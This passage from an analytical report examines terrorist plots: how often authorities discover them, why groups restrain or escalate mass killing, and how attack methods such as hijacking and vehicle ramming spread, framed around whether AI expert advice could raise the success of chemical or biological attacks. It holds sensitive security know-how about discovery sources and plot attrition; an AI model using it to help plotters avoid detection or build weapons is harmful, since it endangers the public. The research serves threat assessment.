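Only 14 of the 114 plots were discovered while the plotters were acquiring capabilities or practising, the stages that technical advice would be most likely to shorten. This suggests that faster technical work would do less to prevent discovery than the simple formula implies. But most of these plots involved guns or bombs, and a biological project would probably spend much longer in those stages and have more chances to attract attention.

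### Which plots do the authorities stop?

*The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023), the largest American study, covers 1,433 extremist crimes from 1990 to 2021. It counts a plot as foiled if the authorities stopped it before the plotters could try to use a weapon, and as failed if the plotters tried but made an error or the weapon didn't work. A mass-casualty plot is one meant to kill or injure at least four people.

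| Type of plot | Foiled | Failed | Weapon used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property crime | 14.4% | 9.1% | 76.5% |
| Low-casualty violence | 41.4% | 7.0% | 51.6% |
| Mass-casualty violence | 63.8% | 8.3% | 27.9% |

More ambitious plots were therefore more likely to end in an arrest, while the failure rate hardly changed. But ambitious plots don't necessarily take longer to prepare, since many mass-casualty plots needed little more than a gun and a target. The police may also put more effort into stopping them.

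Jensen and colleagues then compared 1,532 observations of violent plots, holding other traits constant. Bombings and assassinations, grouped together as difficult plots, had 82 percent lower odds of success than other plots. For a plot with the average 30 percent chance of success, this would mean a chance of about 7 percent. The Anti-Defamation League counted 55 attempted far-right bombings, nine of which led to a detonation, according to The Trace (2017). Neither result shows how much of the difference came from discovery and how much from faulty bombs.

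Plotters who tried to recruit others had 82 percent lower odds of success, which fits the idea that each new person is a risk. But each additional connection to another extremist was associated with 26 percent higher odds. Existing contacts may provide skills and help, while a stranger may be an informant or may report the approach. An informant's presence was associated with 93 percent lower odds of success, and a tip from a bystander with 92 percent lower odds.

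Jensen and colleagues found that police most often learned of the mass-casualty plots they foiled from community tips (33 percent), followed by informants and undercover agents (about 25 percent). Surveillance accounted for only 2 percent. In START's data on jihadist plots, surveillance was the most common source, at 36 percent. American authorities concentrated on jihadists after 2001, which probably explains some of the difference, and the two projects may also have classified similar cases differently. Neither project has a separate category for tips from shops or other suppliers, so their data can't be used to measure how often a purchase leads to a plot's discovery.

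Sting operations make all these figures harder to interpret. *American Jihadi Terrorism*, which compares homicides with unsuccessful plots, describes a dispute over whether people who plan attacks with informants resemble actual terrorists. Civil liberties groups have suggested that they may not. If so, some of these plots would not have led to an attack even without an arrest, and counting them as discoveries overstates a more capable group's risk of being discovered.

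### What attack counts hide in Europe

The evidence on large plots is similar in Europe. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023) found that counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2 percent of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe. Launched attacks alone suggest a trend towards small operations by individuals, but networks have kept planning large ones, which the authorities have stopped. Some of the apparent preference for simple attacks therefore results from police work.

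Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, call the loss of plots before they become attacks "plot attrition". In their analysis of jihadism in Europe, common research designs could give different results depending on whether researchers counted plots or attacks. They found that accounting for how capable each country's security services are did not solve this problem.

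### Two ricin cases

In June 2018, German police arrested a Tunisian man in Cologne after a foreign intelligence service had reportedly noticed his online purchases. He had made ricin in his flat. Prosecutors said he and his German wife had decided on an attack the previous autumn, so the plot lasted roughly eight months, close to Kaplan's average. In 2020, a Düsseldorf court sentenced him to ten years in prison and her to eight. The Algemeiner's *There Is an Outsized Islamist Terrorist Threat in Europe* (2021) counts 17 jihadist attacks that Germany foiled since 2009, including a ricin plot by a couple.

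The police ended this project, whereas Aum's biological work failed because its products harmed nobody. The couple had produced the poison but had not yet used it, so nobody knows how many people they could have harmed. A purchase that exposes a plot can stop it even when the technical work is succeeding.

In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested three men, including a doctor they accused of trying to make ricin for a terrorist attack. Police said they also found pistols. No court had tested these claims at the time of the arrests, so they are weaker evidence than the German convictions. If they are true, the group had also looked for ordinary weapons, which gave the police another way to find it.

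Both cases show that even a very small group can attract attention. But they are public because the police made arrests, so they can't show what share of such projects the police find.

### Projects that nobody stopped in time

Aum is the main counterexample, because it worked on chemical and biological weapons for about five years under weak policing. If a project faces a constant 5 percent risk of discovery each month, it has less than a 5 percent chance of staying undiscovered for that long. Aum either was very lucky or faced a much lower risk. Even at a monthly risk of about 1.1 percent, it would have had only an even chance of staying undiscovered.

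The length of a project is therefore a poor guide to its risk of discovery unless one also knows how closely the authorities are watching. Fear of discovery did delay Aum's work, as when it expected a raid in 1990. Such delays can lengthen a project and give the authorities more time to find it.

Lone attackers are another difficulty for the theory. START classified only 14 percent of the jihadist plots it studied as the work of true lone wolves, who had no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with supporters. Of the plots by definite or possible lone wolves, 63.2 percent had at least some success. LSE's *Vulnerable targets, lone actors, and unsophisticated weaponry are increasingly common trends* (2017) presents a study by Brent Klein, Jeff Gruenewald and Brent Smith of 30 years of American far-right attacks. The study also linked lone actors to success, but simple weapons predicted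 success in only about half of its statistical models.

Jensen and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between lone actors and others once they accounted for other traits. The definition of a lone actor may explain this. Two-thirds of START's plots involved only one plotter, but many of those plotters had contact with supporters or with informants they mistook for supporters.

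Lone attackers leave fewer signs partly because many of them choose weapons that need little preparation, so their success doesn't show that one person could build a complex weapon unnoticed. Someone working alone on a complex weapon might take longer because nobody would share the work. Expert advice from an AI system could replace some of the help that person would otherwise need from others, but their questions may leave a record for investigators.

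### Deterrence or displacement?

The danger of discovery may deter some people from violence. Others may switch to an easier weapon, which criminologists call displacement. Jensen and colleagues found signs of displacement. The share of American plots involving explosives fell from nearly half in the first decade of this century to 31.5 percent in 2011–2021, while the share involving firearms nearly doubled. They note that bombs and toxic agents usually require long preparation, which gives outsiders more chances to notice.

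American extremists can buy guns easily, and their targets changed over the same years, so the trend doesn't prove that fear of discovery caused the change in weapons. As weapons changed, the share of plots that achieved their immediate goals fell from 48.4 percent in the 1990s to 25.4 percent in the latest decade, partly because mass-casualty plots replaced property crimes, which succeed more often.

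Evidence for deterrence is harder to find, because someone who never starts a project leaves no record. Deterrence seems to have limits, since jihadist networks in the European data have kept planning large attacks despite repeated arrests.

Displacement does not always reduce deaths. If a group abandons a biological project that would have worked and turns to guns, it will probably kill fewer people. But if the project would have failed, as Aum's did, the group may kill more people with guns than it would have by continuing the project. Police pressure on complex weapons may therefore reduce the risk of a rare catastrophe while doing little to prevent ordinary attacks, or even increasing them.

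Wider access to expert advice could also make arrest figures misleading. Suppose that 100 groups start 24-month projects, each with the hypothetical 5 percent risk of discovery per month. The authorities discover about 71 of them and miss 29. If advice shortens every project to 12 months and persuades another 100 groups to try, the authorities discover about 92 of the 200 and miss 108. Arrests would rise by about 30 percent while the number of undiscovered projects nearly quadrupled, although many of those could still fail for technical reasons.

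## Do strategy and supporters restrain mass killing?

Many terrorist groups may never start a weapons project because mass killing would damage their cause. The best-known version of this argument comes from Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at RAND. According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), he told a 1975 meeting at Los Alamos that terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". Later attacks led him to revise this claim, but groups that depend on other people's goodwill still have reasons to avoid mass killing.

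### How Jenkins changed his mind

In *High Technology Terrorism and Surrogate War*, Jenkins (1975) described terrorism as violence meant to affect an audience. He thought terrorists could already have caused widespread casualties by means much easier than building an atomic bomb, and asked why they had not. Part of his answer was moral, since he believed few terrorists were "wanton killers". He also argued that high death tolls did not necessarily help a group and could provoke a backlash, and that most groups had to live among the people they attacked. He thought foreign terrorists or "local lunatics" could still carry out a large attack.

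He still held this view ten years later. In a report covered by the Los Angeles Times (1985), he said that killing large numbers of people with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would not serve most groups' purposes, although he warned that terrorism might become more violent. Bruce Hoffman challenged the maxim in the 1990s, according to Miller's *Catastrophe Update*. Hoffman's argument was about religious terrorists, who may care less what a human audience thinks.

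By 2006 Jenkins had largely accepted the criticism, and wrote in *The New Age of Terrorism* that many terrorists "want a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". The worst attacks had killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands on 11 September 2001. Jenkins gave several reasons why the old limits no longer held. Long conflicts had brutalised groups, and their more squeamish members had left. Terrorism had become so common that it took more deaths to make headlines, and ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had replaced political programmes.

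He thought some restraint remained. Some groups still did less than they could, and even the most fanatical jihadists argued about whether killing Muslim bystanders or beheading hostages was counterproductive. In a published debate, *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016), he still argued that people exaggerated the danger of nuclear terrorism.

### What supporters will tolerate

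On 8 November 1987 an IRA bomb killed eleven people, nearly all of them civilians, at a Remembrance Sunday ceremony in Enniskillen. The IRA said it had been aiming at soldiers. The attack appalled many Irish nationalists, and in the 1989 local elections the IRA's political wing, Sinn Féin, lost four of its eight seats on Fermanagh council, which covers the town. But the IRA's campaign continued for almost ten more years. In October 1993 it bombed a fish shop on the Shankill Road in Belfast, killing nine civilians and one of the bombers.

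The reaction to the Omagh bombing had a faster effect. On 15 August 1998 a car bomb planted by the Real IRA, a splinter group that opposed the peace process, killed 29 people and unborn twins after misleading telephone warnings. The group apologised within days and declared a ceasefire within a month. It was especially vulnerable to public anger because 71 percent of voters in Northern Ireland had approved the peace agreement that May. However, it returned to violence in 2000.

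Both groups said they had not meant to kill so many civilians. The two bombings therefore show what a group can lose by killing people its supporters care about, but not how often groups reject a deadlier weapon to avoid that loss.

In *Zawahiri’s Letter to Zarqawi*, written in July 2005, al-Qaeda leader al-Zawahiri (2005) advised Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaeda in Iraq, that every military action had political consequences. He called popular support from Muslims the movement's "strongest weapon" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2005). He also warned that gruesome killings of fellow believers could turn Muslim opinion against the group, according to the Mail & Guardian.

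The US government made the letter public and said it had the "highest confidence" that it was authentic (RFE/RL, 2005). The Jamestown Foundation's *Is al-Zawahiri's Letter to al-Zarqawi a Fake?* raised the possibility that it was forged. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Letter Exposes New Leader* (2010), a later letter to Zarqawi from 'Atiyah, another senior al-Qaeda figure, confirmed that Zawahiri had written the first letter.

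In November 2005, Zarqawi's group bombed three hotels in Amman, Jordan, killing about 60 people. 'Atiyah later told him that the bombings had alienated fellow Sunnis, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's summary. Pew Research Center surveys support his claim. The share of Jordanians with at least some confidence in Osama bin Laden fell from about 60 percent in 2005 to 24 percent in 2006.

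Zawahiri's advice did not prevent the Amman bombings, although Zarqawi may never have received it. The advice also concerned the killing of Muslims. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Zarqawi accepted that Muslim blood was inviolable but thought unbelievers could be killed wherever they lived and whatever they did. Supporters who hate to see their own people die may not object to mass killing in a distant enemy country. Most of al-Qaeda's supporters lived far from New York, while the IRA bombed towns where its own supporters lived.

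### Sponsors, retaliation and dissent

A state that arms or shelters a group can insist on limits, because other states may punish it for what the group does. Jenkins gives the example of Libya, which became more cautious after the United States bombed it. But many sponsors withdrew when the Cold War ended, and Jenkins says governments lost both influence and a source of information as sponsorship declined. Groups also found other income. Armed groups had avoided kidnapping for ransom because it made them look like criminals, but more took it up once it brought in tens of millions of dollars. Sponsors seldom leave a public record of what they forbid, so it is hard to know how many attacks they have prevented.

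The risk of retaliation does not always deter a group that has territory, camps or a government to lose. Al-Qaeda had all its camps in a country whose rulers protected it, and it attacked the United States despite the prospect of an invasion. According to the 9/11 Commission, the Taliban leader Mullah Omar opposed an attack on the United States, and several of al-Qaeda's senior members agreed with him, but Bin Laden overruled them. Within three months of the attack, al-Qaeda had lost its safe haven.

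Dissent can have more effect when members might leave over it. A leader who expects many members to leave may cancel a mass-killing attack to keep the group together. But if the objectors do leave, the remaining members will find the next such attack easier to accept, which is part of Jenkins's explanation for why terrorists abandoned their earlier limits on killing.

### The subway plot that Zawahiri called off

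The most direct evidence that strategy can stop a chemical attack is a plot against the New York subway in early 2003. The journalist Ron Suskind revealed it in a 2006 book, which Time excerpted as *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*. In his account, a cell had already studied the subway and was 45 days from releasing poison gas when Zawahiri called off the attack. Suskind's informant, whom he calls Ali, did not know why.

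Others have offered two reasons, with opposite implications. Aimen Dean, a British agent inside al-Qaeda, says Zawahiri feared that the United States would claim Saddam Hussein had supplied the weapon and use the attack to justify invading Iraq. *The Memoir of a British Spy in Al-Qaeda* (Orton, 2019) describes this account and says that details in Suskind's book exposed Dean as an informant. If Dean is right, Zawahiri gave up an attack because of the political effects he expected, as Jenkins's theory predicts.

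The other explanation is that al-Qaeda's leaders thought the attack was too small. Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer who led the American effort to find out whether al-Qaeda had weapons of mass destruction, writes in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that Zawahiri cancelled it for "something better". He thinks the leaders wanted nuclear weapons or anthrax, had little interest in crude poisons and saw no value in an attack that would look minor after 11 September. Suskind reports in *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway* that Vice President Dick Cheney wondered the same thing when officials briefed the president. If so, the leaders' ambition prevented a smaller attack but might have led to a much larger one.

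The plot may also have been less advanced than Suskind reported. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, said in ABC News' *Questions Surround Alleged al Qaeda Cyanide Plot* (2006) that Zawahiri was too isolated to control a plot inside the United States, and that a team that was ready would have attacked. Law enforcement sources told ABC News that al-Qaeda's leaders had discussed the plan but that there was no evidence of a cell waiting to carry it out. According to a Washington Times review of Dean's memoir (2018), the weapon never became usable. The Independent reported that one official doubted the weapon would kill everyone in a single carriage and said a pistol could.

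All these accounts rely on intelligence sources or on people with a reputation to defend. Al-Qaeda's leaders probably considered the attack and did not go ahead, but their reason is too uncertain for the case to be good evidence of restraint.

### Permission to kill millions

Moral limits are hard to observe, but people sometimes reveal them by asking for an exemption. In May 2003 Nasir al-Fahd, a radical Saudi cleric, ruled that Muslims could use weapons of mass destruction against the United States. He argued that they could respond to an aggressor in kind, and cited an estimate that American weapons had killed nearly ten million Muslims. The terrorism researcher Anne Stenersen notes that people often present the ruling as proof that al-Qaeda intended to use such weapons.

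The ruling is weak evidence of a plan, because al-Qaeda had begun its biological work four years earlier and so evidently had not waited for al-Fahd's permission. But he would have had little need to argue the point if everyone in the movement had already agreed. Mowatt-Larssen told RFE/RL that killing on this scale required a completely different justification, even from the one for the 11 September attacks (*Do we "get" Al-Qaeda and its goals?*).

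The Washington Times (2003) reported that in November 2003 the Saudi authorities took al-Fahd from prison to a television studio, where he withdrew his support for militants and condemned suicide bombings. Because he was a prisoner, his recantation was unlikely to convince anyone who had found his arguments persuasive. His ruling on weapons of mass destruction later circulated on a jihadist forum during a discussion of a video about nuclear weapons, according to Jihadica's *Nasir al-Fahd's Ruling on WMD*. A religious limit may therefore be easier to remove than a practical one, because a single cleric can supply a justification that his readers can still accept after he recants.

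### Does killing civilians cost groups what they want?

If mass killing damages a group's cause, groups that attack civilians should achieve less. The political scientist Max Abrahms tested this in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006). He looked at 28 groups on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved about 7 percent of their 42 policy goals. Groups that mainly attacked civilians consistently failed. He argues that they failed because people infer a group's aims from its methods, so a government whose civilians are dying concludes that the attackers want to destroy its society and sees no point in making concessions.

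A sample of 28 groups is small, and groups may turn to terrorism because they are already too weak to win in other ways. *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (Abrahms, 2012) compared 125 violent campaigns and found that, after controlling for other differences, campaigns against civilians were significantly less likely to win concessions than campaigns against military targets. *Do Terrorists Win?* (Fortna, 2015) found that rebels who used terrorism in civil wars were less likely to win or reach a settlement, but that their wars lasted longer, which a group that mainly wants to survive might regard as a success.

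Other researchers disagree. In *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014), Jakana Thomas found that governments in African civil wars between 1989 and 2010 were more likely to negotiate with rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks, and offered them more concessions. In *Does Terrorism Work?* (2010), Eric Gould and Esteban Klor found that attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory, but that the effect reversed once the violence passed a certain level. These results may be compatible if some violence against civilians pressures a government but a great deal of it hardens opinion. A weapon meant to kill thousands would go far beyond the level of violence in any of these studies.

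Even if Abrahms is right, his result doesn't show that groups are restrained, because many attacked civilians even though doing so failed. Their leaders may have misjudged the effect or wanted revenge more than concessions, and some lacked control over their members. In *Explaining Terrorism* (2015), Abrahms and Philip Potter found that groups with weak or decentralised leadership were more likely to attack civilians. A constituency therefore restrains a group best when the group's leaders care about public reaction and can enforce their decisions.

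### Who has no supporters to lose?

Rasmussen and Hafez report that participants in the 2010 workshop on innovation also expected less restraint from groups with grandiose or apocalyptic beliefs, or deep feelings of humiliation, than from groups with clearly defined objectives. Aum, whose leader wanted to bring on the apocalypse, is the obvious example. But not every sect wants mass death. In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave 751 people in Oregon nonfatal food poisoning, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election.

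Strategy and supporters may only partly restrain transnational jihadists. These groups have supporters, money and recruits to lose, but their supporters may tolerate or welcome mass killing in an enemy country. Their leaders can still decide that a particular attack is unwise, while a person acting alone has no leader to make that judgment.

Violent accelerationists want to hasten the collapse of society, so they seek public outrage and a harsh government response. In January 2025 the US State Department designated the Terrorgram Collective, an online accelerationist network, as a terrorist organisation. Its members celebrated mass murderers as "saints". An attacker who wants their approval has a reason to kill more people, unlike the IRA, whose audience gave it reasons to limit killing. Yet the attacks and plots that the State Department linked to the network were a shooting in Slovakia,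 a knife attack in Turkey and a plan to attack energy facilities in New Jersey.

Some recent attackers have no recognisable political programme. On 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old man who believed that people should not be born set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself and injured four others. That year the FBI began using the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for crimes motivated by hatred of society as a whole and a wish to see it collapse.

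Nobody has counted the people who would accept mass killing and have no supporters to lose, but a reasonable guess is that the United States and Britain together have hundreds, perhaps a few thousand, and that only a handful attack in any year. By May 2025 the FBI was conducting more than 250 investigations into 764, a nihilistic online network, and its offshoots, but much of this work concerned adults and teenagers who coerced children into sexual acts or self-harm. In the year to March 2025, Prevent, the British government's counter-radicalisation programme, received 8,778 referrals, of which about 4,900 (56 percent) involved people with no identified ideology. Most of these were probably troubled young people who would never attack anyone. Organised groups that would accept mass killing and have no supporters to lose are much rarer, and Aum is still the only one to have run large chemical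 and biological programmes.

Even a small number of people who want to kill as many others as possible could matter if their main obstacle is a lack of technical skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 such people and one in 200, or five in total, could make a complex weapon. If expert advice raised the share to one in 50, there would be 20, although nobody's intentions had changed. But most such people are isolated and short of money, and many are too impatient for a long project.

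One British case shows that having a dangerous substance may have little effect on what an attacker does. On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, then 17, killed three girls at a dance class in Southport. He had been referred to Prevent three times, and prosecutors found no ideology behind the attack. Police discovered that he had made ricin at home, and in January 2025 he pleaded guilty to producing it. He had no supporters to lose and evidently wanted to kill many people, but he left the ricin at home and used a kitchen knife.

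## How do attack methods spread after a visible success?

When an attacker succeeds with an unusual method, people who have never met him may copy it. Researchers call this contagion, meaning that further attacks of one kind become more likely because people saw an earlier one succeed. Aeroplane hijacking and vehicle ramming both spread this way. The nerve-agent attack in Tokyo and the anthrax letters of 2001 were just as famous, but almost nobody managed to repeat them.

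### Teaching, imitation or the same conditions?

Horowitz distinguished direct teaching from imitation at a distance in his study of suicide bombing. Two groups may also arrive at the same method independently because they faced similar conditions. Teaching usually leaves evidence of contact, such as the arrival of Islamic State trainers in the Lake Chad basin around the time drone attacks began there. Imitation needs no contact, so researchers look for attackers who say whom they copied, or for a burst of similar attacks soon after a famous one. If similar conditions are the cause, the method should also appear among people who had never heard of the earlier attack.

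Early studies relied mostly on timing and location. In 1980 Midlarsky, Crenshaw and Yoshida used models of random and clustered attacks to study international terrorism from 1968 to 1974. They concluded that attacks in Latin America and Western Europe had encouraged others. START's *An increase in VEO attacks in one location* (2012) explains that they had expected groups to imitate attacks in more prestigious countries, but Western Europe seemed to follow Latin America. Heyman and Mickolus objected that a rise in attacks in one region after the other did not show that one had influenced the other. *The Contagious Diffusion of Worldwide Terrorism* (LaFree, Xie and Matanock, 2018) describes this dispute and reports its own test on 148 countries from 1970 to 2013.

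LaFree and colleagues looked for countries that moved from a low to a high level of terrorism in a year when a neighbour's level was already high. This happened in only 69 of 6,216 cases, or 1.1 percent. Increases without such a neighbour were about one and a half times as common, and the ratio did not rise consistently as the internet spread. But they counted all attacks together, and attackers can switch from bombs to vehicles without changing the total, so the result doesn't rule out the spread of a particular method.

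In *How Terrorism Spreads*, the political scientist Sara Polo tested whether ethnic groups without political power imitate others in the same position. She linked organisations in the Global Terrorism Database to the ethnic groups they claimed to represent, producing about 22,000 observations, each covering one group in one year between 1970 and 2009. She treated two groups as connected if both were excluded from state power and they lived within 200 kilometres of each other or in neighbouring countries.

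A group that faced active discrimination was about five times as likely to use terrorism if at least one connected group in a neighbouring country had done so the year before, although the chance remained low. In a second model, where groups could influence each other, this influence accounted for about half of the total effect of discrimination on terrorism. This does not mean that imitation causes half of all terrorism.

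When Polo linked groups by shared exclusion but not by proximity, the effect disappeared. News coverage would have reached distant groups too, so the result suggests personal contact or a local example mattered more than watching from afar. She studied why groups take up terrorism at all, and a campaign needs recruits, weapons and training, which a nearby group can help provide. Her study leaves out lone attackers, who may need none of these.

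### How one attack can lead to several

In a self-exciting model, each attack temporarily raises the rate of further attacks:

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

Here λ(*t*) is the rate of attacks at time *t*, and μ is the background rate without contagion. The function *g* is the extra rate due to an earlier attack at time *t*ᵢ, and it fades over time. The sum covers all earlier attacks.

Suppose each attack directly triggers *n* others on average. If *n* is 0.5, one attack leads to 0.5 others, which lead to 0.25, then 0.125 and so on, adding up to one further attack. The general formula is *n*/(1 − *n*), so the total rises steeply as *n* approaches 1, from four further attacks when *n* is 0.8 to nine when *n* is 0.9. If *n* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. A particular chain may still end by chance, but the process as a whole will not fade until somebody introduces a countermeasure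 or the supply of imitators runs out.

*Dynamics of terrorism* (Hamilton and Hamilton, 1983) fitted contagion models to international attacks in 16 countries between 1968 and 1978. It found some evidence that an "epidemic" of attacks was easier to reverse in less democratic, poorer and less educated societies, perhaps because their governments could more easily use repression. But shared conditions can look like contagion in these models. If a war raises the number of attacks everywhere for a year, the attacks will cluster even if none inspired another.

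### The hijacking waves

Hijackings are a better test because researchers know how most of them ended. Before the mid-1960s there were never more than ten a year worldwide. In 1969 hijackers tried to seize 39 flights from American airports, many of them to reach Cuba. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper hijacked a plane, extorted $200,000 from the airline, parachuted out and disappeared. Many others then tried to hijack planes for ransom.

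In 1986, Holden estimated how many American hijackings between 1968 and 1972 were responses to earlier successes. The first three rows below give his results, as reported in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005). The last two rows are rough calculations from those results.

| | Hijackings for transport | Hijackings for extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Further attempts per success | 0.75 | 2 |
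| Median delay | 60 days | 44 days |
| Share of all attempts due to contagion | 53% | 85% |
| Implied success rate | 71% | 43% |
| Total further attempts per attempt | 1.1 | 5.7 |

Each success in the extortion wave led to two further attempts, and Holden found that failures inspired none. Fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so each attempt led directly to about 0.85 more on average, just below the 1 needed to keep the wave going indefinitely. If the authorities had halved the success rate, this average would have fallen to about 0.43, and the total number of further attempts resulting directly or indirectly from each one from 5.7 to 0.7. A modest improvement in security can therefore prevent many more attacks than it directly stops.

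In early 1973 American airports introduced metal detectors and stationed police at passenger checkpoints, and the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers. Only two American hijackings occurred that year. Dugan and colleagues estimate that a hijacker's chance of success on a typical flight from the United States fell from 30 to 5 percent. They cannot separate the effects of the measures because the measures all began within about a month.

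They also tested for contagion in 826 hijacking attempts worldwide up to 1985, and found that the next hijacking came sooner after a cluster of successes. They write that clusters of attempts had no such effect when successes and failures were counted together. However, the negative coefficient in their table seems to imply that they did, so it is less certain that only successes are contagious.

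Among the 123 terrorist hijackings in the study's data, a cluster of successes made no difference to the rate of further attempts. This may be because the researchers counted a hijacking as successful only if the hijackers reached their destination and avoided immediate arrest or death. The attacks of 11 September 2001 failed by that standard. Terrorists who wanted publicity may have copied hijackings that the researchers counted as failures. Most hijackings also had motives other than terrorism. The criminologist Susan Fahey and her colleagues classed only 122 of 1,019 hijackings between 1948 and 2007 as terrorism.

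Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's *How Terror Evolves* (2020) compares changes in terrorist techniques to biological evolution. People try variations on a technique, and others keep the ones that work in their circumstances. Hijacking fits this pattern. Fugitives used it for transport, criminals for ransom, and armed groups to gain publicity or free prisoners. An imitator may therefore keep the basic method but change its purpose.

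### Vehicle ramming before and after Nice

In 1973 Olga Hepnarová drove a lorry into people waiting for a tram in Prague and killed eight, but no series of similar attacks followed. Palestinian militants carried out three ramming attacks on Israeli civilians within a few months in 2008, and in 2015 and 2016 such attacks happened almost monthly, according to Argentino, Maher and Winter (2021), in *Violent Extremist Innovation*.

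Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen recommended driving vehicles into crowds in an English-language magazine in October 2010, but its supporters did not immediately respond. Islamic State's spokesman, Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, briefly mentioned the method in a speech in September 2014. On 14 July 2016 Mohamed Lahouaiej-Bouhlel drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Attackers used the same method in Berlin that December and in London, Stockholm, Barcelona and New York in 2017.

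Argentino and colleagues conclude that the example of Nice did more to spread the method than instructions from either organisation. The timing supports this, since almost six years passed between the magazine article and Nice, and several attacks then followed within 18 months. But they probably underrate al-Adnani's speech, because about four weeks after it a man in Quebec ran over two Canadian soldiers, killing one.

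By 2016, Islamic State was also losing territory, and supporters who could no longer easily travel to Syria were looking for ways to attack at home. Some of them would probably have used vehicles even without the example of the Nice attack.

Attackers with other ideologies also used vehicles, which is stronger evidence of imitation because they had no reason to obey Islamic State. In June 2017 Darren Osborne drove a van into Muslims near a London mosque, killing one, in revenge for an attack at London Bridge that had also begun with a van. Two months later a white supremacist drove into protesters in Charlottesville, Virginia, and killed a woman. Alek Minassian, who killed ten people with a van in Toronto in 2018, named an earlier killer as his inspiration and said he hoped to inspire others. The judge at his trial doubted parts of his account and thought he wanted notoriety, so an attacker's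 own statement is imperfect evidence.

Vincent Miller and Keith Hayward explain vehicle attacks with the ideas of Gabriel Tarde, a nineteenth-century sociologist who thought imitation was central to social life. In a passage that Argentino and colleagues quote, they write that an everyday vehicle lets "marginal actors" strike at the centre of a city. Brian Jenkins and Bruce Butterworth concluded in 2019 that the attackers had little in common except the tactic.

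Jihadist rammings in Western Europe became less frequent after 2017, as cities put up barriers and Islamic State declined, but attackers kept using the method. A driver killed four members of a Muslim family in London, Ontario, in 2021. Another killed six people at a Christmas market in Magdeburg, Germany, in December 2024, and an Islamic State supporter killed 14 in New Orleans less than two weeks later. In October 2025 an attacker in Manchester used a car and a knife outside a synagogue. Attackers no longer need a recent example, because almost everybody now knows about vehicle ramming.

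### Famous attacks that few people copied

If publicity were enough, the attacks in Tokyo in 1995 and by post in 2001 should also have started waves.

| Method | Famous example | What an imitator needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | D. B. Cooper, 1971 | A ticket and a believable threat | Many attempts, until security improved |
| Vehicle ramming | Nice, 2016 | A vehicle and the ability to drive | Attacks in many countries, with varied motives |
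| Nerve agent | Tokyo, 1995 | Skilled chemists, money and a place to work | No comparable attack by an armed group |
| Anthrax letters | United States, 2001 | A dangerous strain and specialist skill | Many hoaxes, but no fatal copies |

The hoaxes suggest that many people wanted the effect of an anthrax letter but could not produce the anthrax. In late 2001 Clayton Waagner, an American anti-abortion extremist, mailed clinics more than 550 letters containing harmless powder that he claimed was anthrax. He copied the envelope, the powder and the threat, which were the parts anyone could reproduce. Some hoaxers presumably did not want to kill, so the number of hoaxes is only a rough guide to how many people would have sent real anthrax.

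Another possible explanation, besides difficulty, is that groups may have decided these attacks were not worth copying. Aum's nerve-agent programme was expensive for the number of people it killed, and the anthrax letters did not advance any known cause. In early 2007 insurgents in Iraq set off a series of truck bombs that also released chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical. The explosions caused most of the deaths, and the attacks had largely stopped by the end of the year. The insurgents could obtain chlorine and repeat the attack, but it gave them little advantage over ordinary bombs.

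Suicide bombing and armed drones fall between these extremes. Both spread widely, but often with help from experienced users. A person can copy a simple method from a news report, but a method that requires skill spreads more slowly and usually through contact. That would also explain why distance mattered for the organised groups in Polo's data but not for individual drivers.

### What if someone clearly succeeded with a complex weapon?

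No armed group has yet used a chemical or biological weapon so successfully that others would obviously want to copy it. A clear success could persuade groups that these weapons were worth the risk, but its influence would depend on who carried out the attack. If the FBI was right that an experienced army scientist sent the anthrax letters, his success gave amateurs little reason to think they could do the same. A successful attack by someone without training would encourage them much more, as the Nice attack did by showing that an ordinary driver could kill dozens of people.

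Suppose, with invented numbers, that each success inspires 20 attempts and one attempt in 100 succeeds. Each success then leads directly to an average of 0.2 more, and the chain soon dies out. To keep going, the chain needs an average of at least 1. The average would be 2 if one attempt in ten succeeded, or if each success inspired 200 attempts at the original success rate. Because the number of attempts and the success rate multiply, publicity and better technical help could together start a wave that neither would start alone.

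A wave of complex attacks would probably develop more slowly than the hijackings did. Hijackers often copied a successful hijacking within two months, but a group starting a biological project might need years, so a first year without copies would be weak evidence that no group was attempting one. The delay would give governments time to restrict materials, watch for similar projects and prepare hospitals. If these measures made the first few imitators fail publicly, others might lose interest, as would-be hijackers apparently did after 1973.

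## What has AI assistance changed in trials and real cases?

In trials, AI systems have made novices much better at written biology tasks, but researchers have not shown that the systems make novices much better at laboratory work. The attackers known to have used chatbots carried out fairly simple attacks, and a search engine could probably have given most of them the same technical information. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it. Because a person can attempt a task for the first time only once, the best trials randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the two groups.

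### Novices in a real laboratory

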